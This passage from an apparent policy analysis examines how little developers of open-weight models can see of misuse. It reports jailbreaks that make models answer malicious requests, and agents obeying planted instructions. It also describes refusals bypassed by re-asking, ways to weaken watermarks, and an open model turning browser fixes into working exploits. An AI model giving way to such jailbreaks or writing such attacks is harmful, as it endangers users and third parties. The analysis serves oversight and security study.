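| Download counts | Rough popularity | Who uses the model, how much and for what |
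| Public derivatives (modified versions that people post online) | How people alter the model | Versions that people keep to themselves |
| Bug reports | Faults that bother honest users | Misuse, and faults nobody reports |
| Traffic on the developer's own hosted version | Prompts, answers and patterns across accounts | Everyone who runs the model elsewhere |
| Outside evaluations | What the model can do and how easily its safeguards fail | What people actually do with it |
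| Security firms' findings | Real attacks and their effects | Undetected attacks and, often, which model the attacker used |

Download counts are useful mainly for comparing models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K2 Thinking was downloaded from Hugging Face less than 5% as often in its first month as gpt-oss was in its own. But Kimi K2 Thinking is much larger and few people can run it at home, so more of its users probably reach it through a hosting company. A host can serve a million people from one download, and a student can add a thousand downloads by running a script that fetches the files every time it starts.

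Request counts from resellers partly fill this gap. DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries through OpenRouter in four weeks, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model it was compared with, though OpenRouter is only one way to access either model.

Public derivatives are more informative because the developer can download and test them. Wallace and colleagues cite several "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek's models that others had posted. A developer who finds one learns that somebody has removed the safeguards, and can measure what the altered model will do. But the developer can't stop people from using the altered model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the research group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that people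 who re-upload modified models don't reliably preserve the restrictions in the original licence.

Bug reports about an open-weight model are harder to interpret than those about a hosted one. According to OpenAI's model card, gpt-oss works best only when conversations follow a particular format. If a user complains of bad answers, the fault could be in the weights, the software running them, or a compressed copy that someone else made. Anthropic took weeks to trace the three bugs in Claude, even though it controlled the servers. OpenAI would have to trace a gpt-oss bug on a machine it has never seen, with only the user's description.

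### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies text as AI-generated. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into "green" and "red" halves at every step, and the software slightly favours green ones. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 will be green. If 130 are green, the text almost certainly has the watermark, since the chance of that happening without one is well under one in 10,000.

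OpenAI or Anthropic could add such a pattern on its own servers, but someone who runs an open-weight model controls the software that picks the tokens and can switch the pattern off. A developer can try to avoid this by training the model itself to favour green tokens, but further training can weaken that preference, even by accident. If fine-tuning reduces the share of green tokens from 65% to 53%, the excess over chance falls to a fifth of what it was. Detection with the same confidence then requires 25 times as much text, or about 5,000 tokens, which is much longer than a phishing email.

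A fingerprint identifies the model instead of the text. For example, a developer can train a model to give a strange answer to a secret question. If an unfamiliar chatbot gives the same answer, it is probably built on the developer's model. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one came from the other. The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework concludes that people can defeat these methods with some effort, but that the methods still make anonymous misuse harder.

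Fingerprints work best against a company that sells a derivative without admitting it, because anyone can test its chatbot for the fingerprint. They are much less useful against an attacker who runs the model privately. Even if investigators recovered the attacker's copy and found the fingerprint, they could identify only the model, not the attacker, because everyone who downloads gpt-oss gets the same files.

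### Moonshot and DeepSeek also run their own services

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, both publish their models' weights and also host the models themselves. On their own services they can log conversations, look for abuse and close accounts, much as OpenAI can with ChatGPT. They can also use what they learn to improve the next version.

Moonshot sometimes offers a model through its API before releasing the weights, so for a short period nobody else has a copy. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot put the model on its API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot kept to that date, which gave it 12 days to find problems and correct them for everyone. That would have been long enough to catch GPT-4o's flattery but not Claude's routing bug, which Anthropic first fixed after 30 days.

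Once a model's weights are published, users have good reasons to run it outside the developer's service. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains how publishing the weights could spread K3 well beyond Moonshot's own computers. The more K3 spreads this way, the smaller the share of its use that Moonshot can observe. The users who stay with Moonshot are also a biased sample, since an attacker who wants to avoid notice has a strong reason to leave.

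These developers, like everyone else, learn about weaknesses in the weights from government evaluations. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. DeepSeek could add filters to its own service, but they wouldn't protect anyone running a downloaded copy.

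Safeguards on later models also did little to stop testers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but testers got round this by asking again. AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive hacking. Moonshot released the model's weights after the tests.

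Independent testing also checks developers' own claims. DeepSeek's report on V4 put it roughly level with leading American models. CAISI found that V4 did worse on some other benchmarks, which CAISI had chosen before seeing the results. CAISI is not neutral, since its 2025 announcement quoted the US commerce secretary boasting that "American AI dominates". But outsiders can download the same weights and repeat many of the tests, which makes bias easier to expose.

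The results of these evaluations don't always come out in time to help. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months. The Kimi K3 results came out within days.

### How much capability is out of view

The gap between open and closed models determines how much an attacker can do without any developer watching. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached an open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

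Ergo had the same overall score as Claude Fable 5, the model for which Anthropic had introduced its 30-day logs in June. Less than six months later, anyone with enough hardware could run Ergo without keeping logs.

Models with the same overall score can differ in hacking ability, which was one of Anthropic's main worries. In mid-October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, based on Z.AI's GLM-5.3, so the best open model was at about the level of closed models in March or April. In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI also observed unusually large jumps in closed models' hacking ability in April 2026, so a gap measured in months may understate the difference in ability.

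*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be the better guide to unfamiliar tasks. Attackers also don't need the best model if an older one is good enough.

### Attackers and defenders in autumn 2026

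Some open models can now do serious damage for little money. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported an experiment with fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, and the code can reveal where the flaw is. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from a victim. Researchers ran this as a test, but a criminal could download the same model and try it.

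There is less evidence of what criminals did. In its November warning, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre mentioned both cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones, but it didn't say how many attackers used each. Victims can usually see an intruder's commands and connections, but not the model that produced them. Google's analysts had the same difficulty with the AI-written script they described in May.

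This uncertainty affects how much harm to attribute to open models. If they didn't exist, some attackers would buy stolen access to Claude or ChatGPT and do much the same thing, but Anthropic or OpenAI would have some chance of noticing them. Open models are also cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

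Defenders benefit from open weights too. Hugging Face's investigators relied on an open-weight model to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's models. Researchers can examine an open model's internal activity directly and test its defences with the same tools an attacker would use. Some of AISI's safety research depends on this access. A company can also rely on a downloaded model to stay unchanged and available, whereas Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks in June.

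Hosting companies can do some of the monitoring that the developer can't, because they receive the prompts and have the customer's payment details. The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework recommends that hosts check customers' identities and watch for misuse. This could stop a careless attacker, but a determined one can take the same model to another host. If he rents a bare server and installs the model himself, the rental company may see only a payment record and heavy chip use.

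Hosts also vary in how well they monitor their own systems. Three hosts in Dragos's experiment had not noticed intruders stealing their customers' prompts. A developer learns what a host finds only if the host decides to share it.

Z.AI tried to get some of this information before giving up control. It let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights last. This order is sensible because the developer can still fix problems that early users find. But Z.AI helped write the framework that presents it as good practice, and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows that the process did not remove the model's ability to write attacks.

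Ordinary companies are also looking at open models for privacy reasons. Forlini reported in October that more of them had begun considering models they could run on their own equipment after the dispute over Anthropic's 30-day logs. Rob Gregory, the head of information security at the consultancy Optiv, described this as "trading control for responsibility". A bank that runs its own model, for example, keeps its data away from AI developers but has to detect a stolen password or a misbehaving agent itself.
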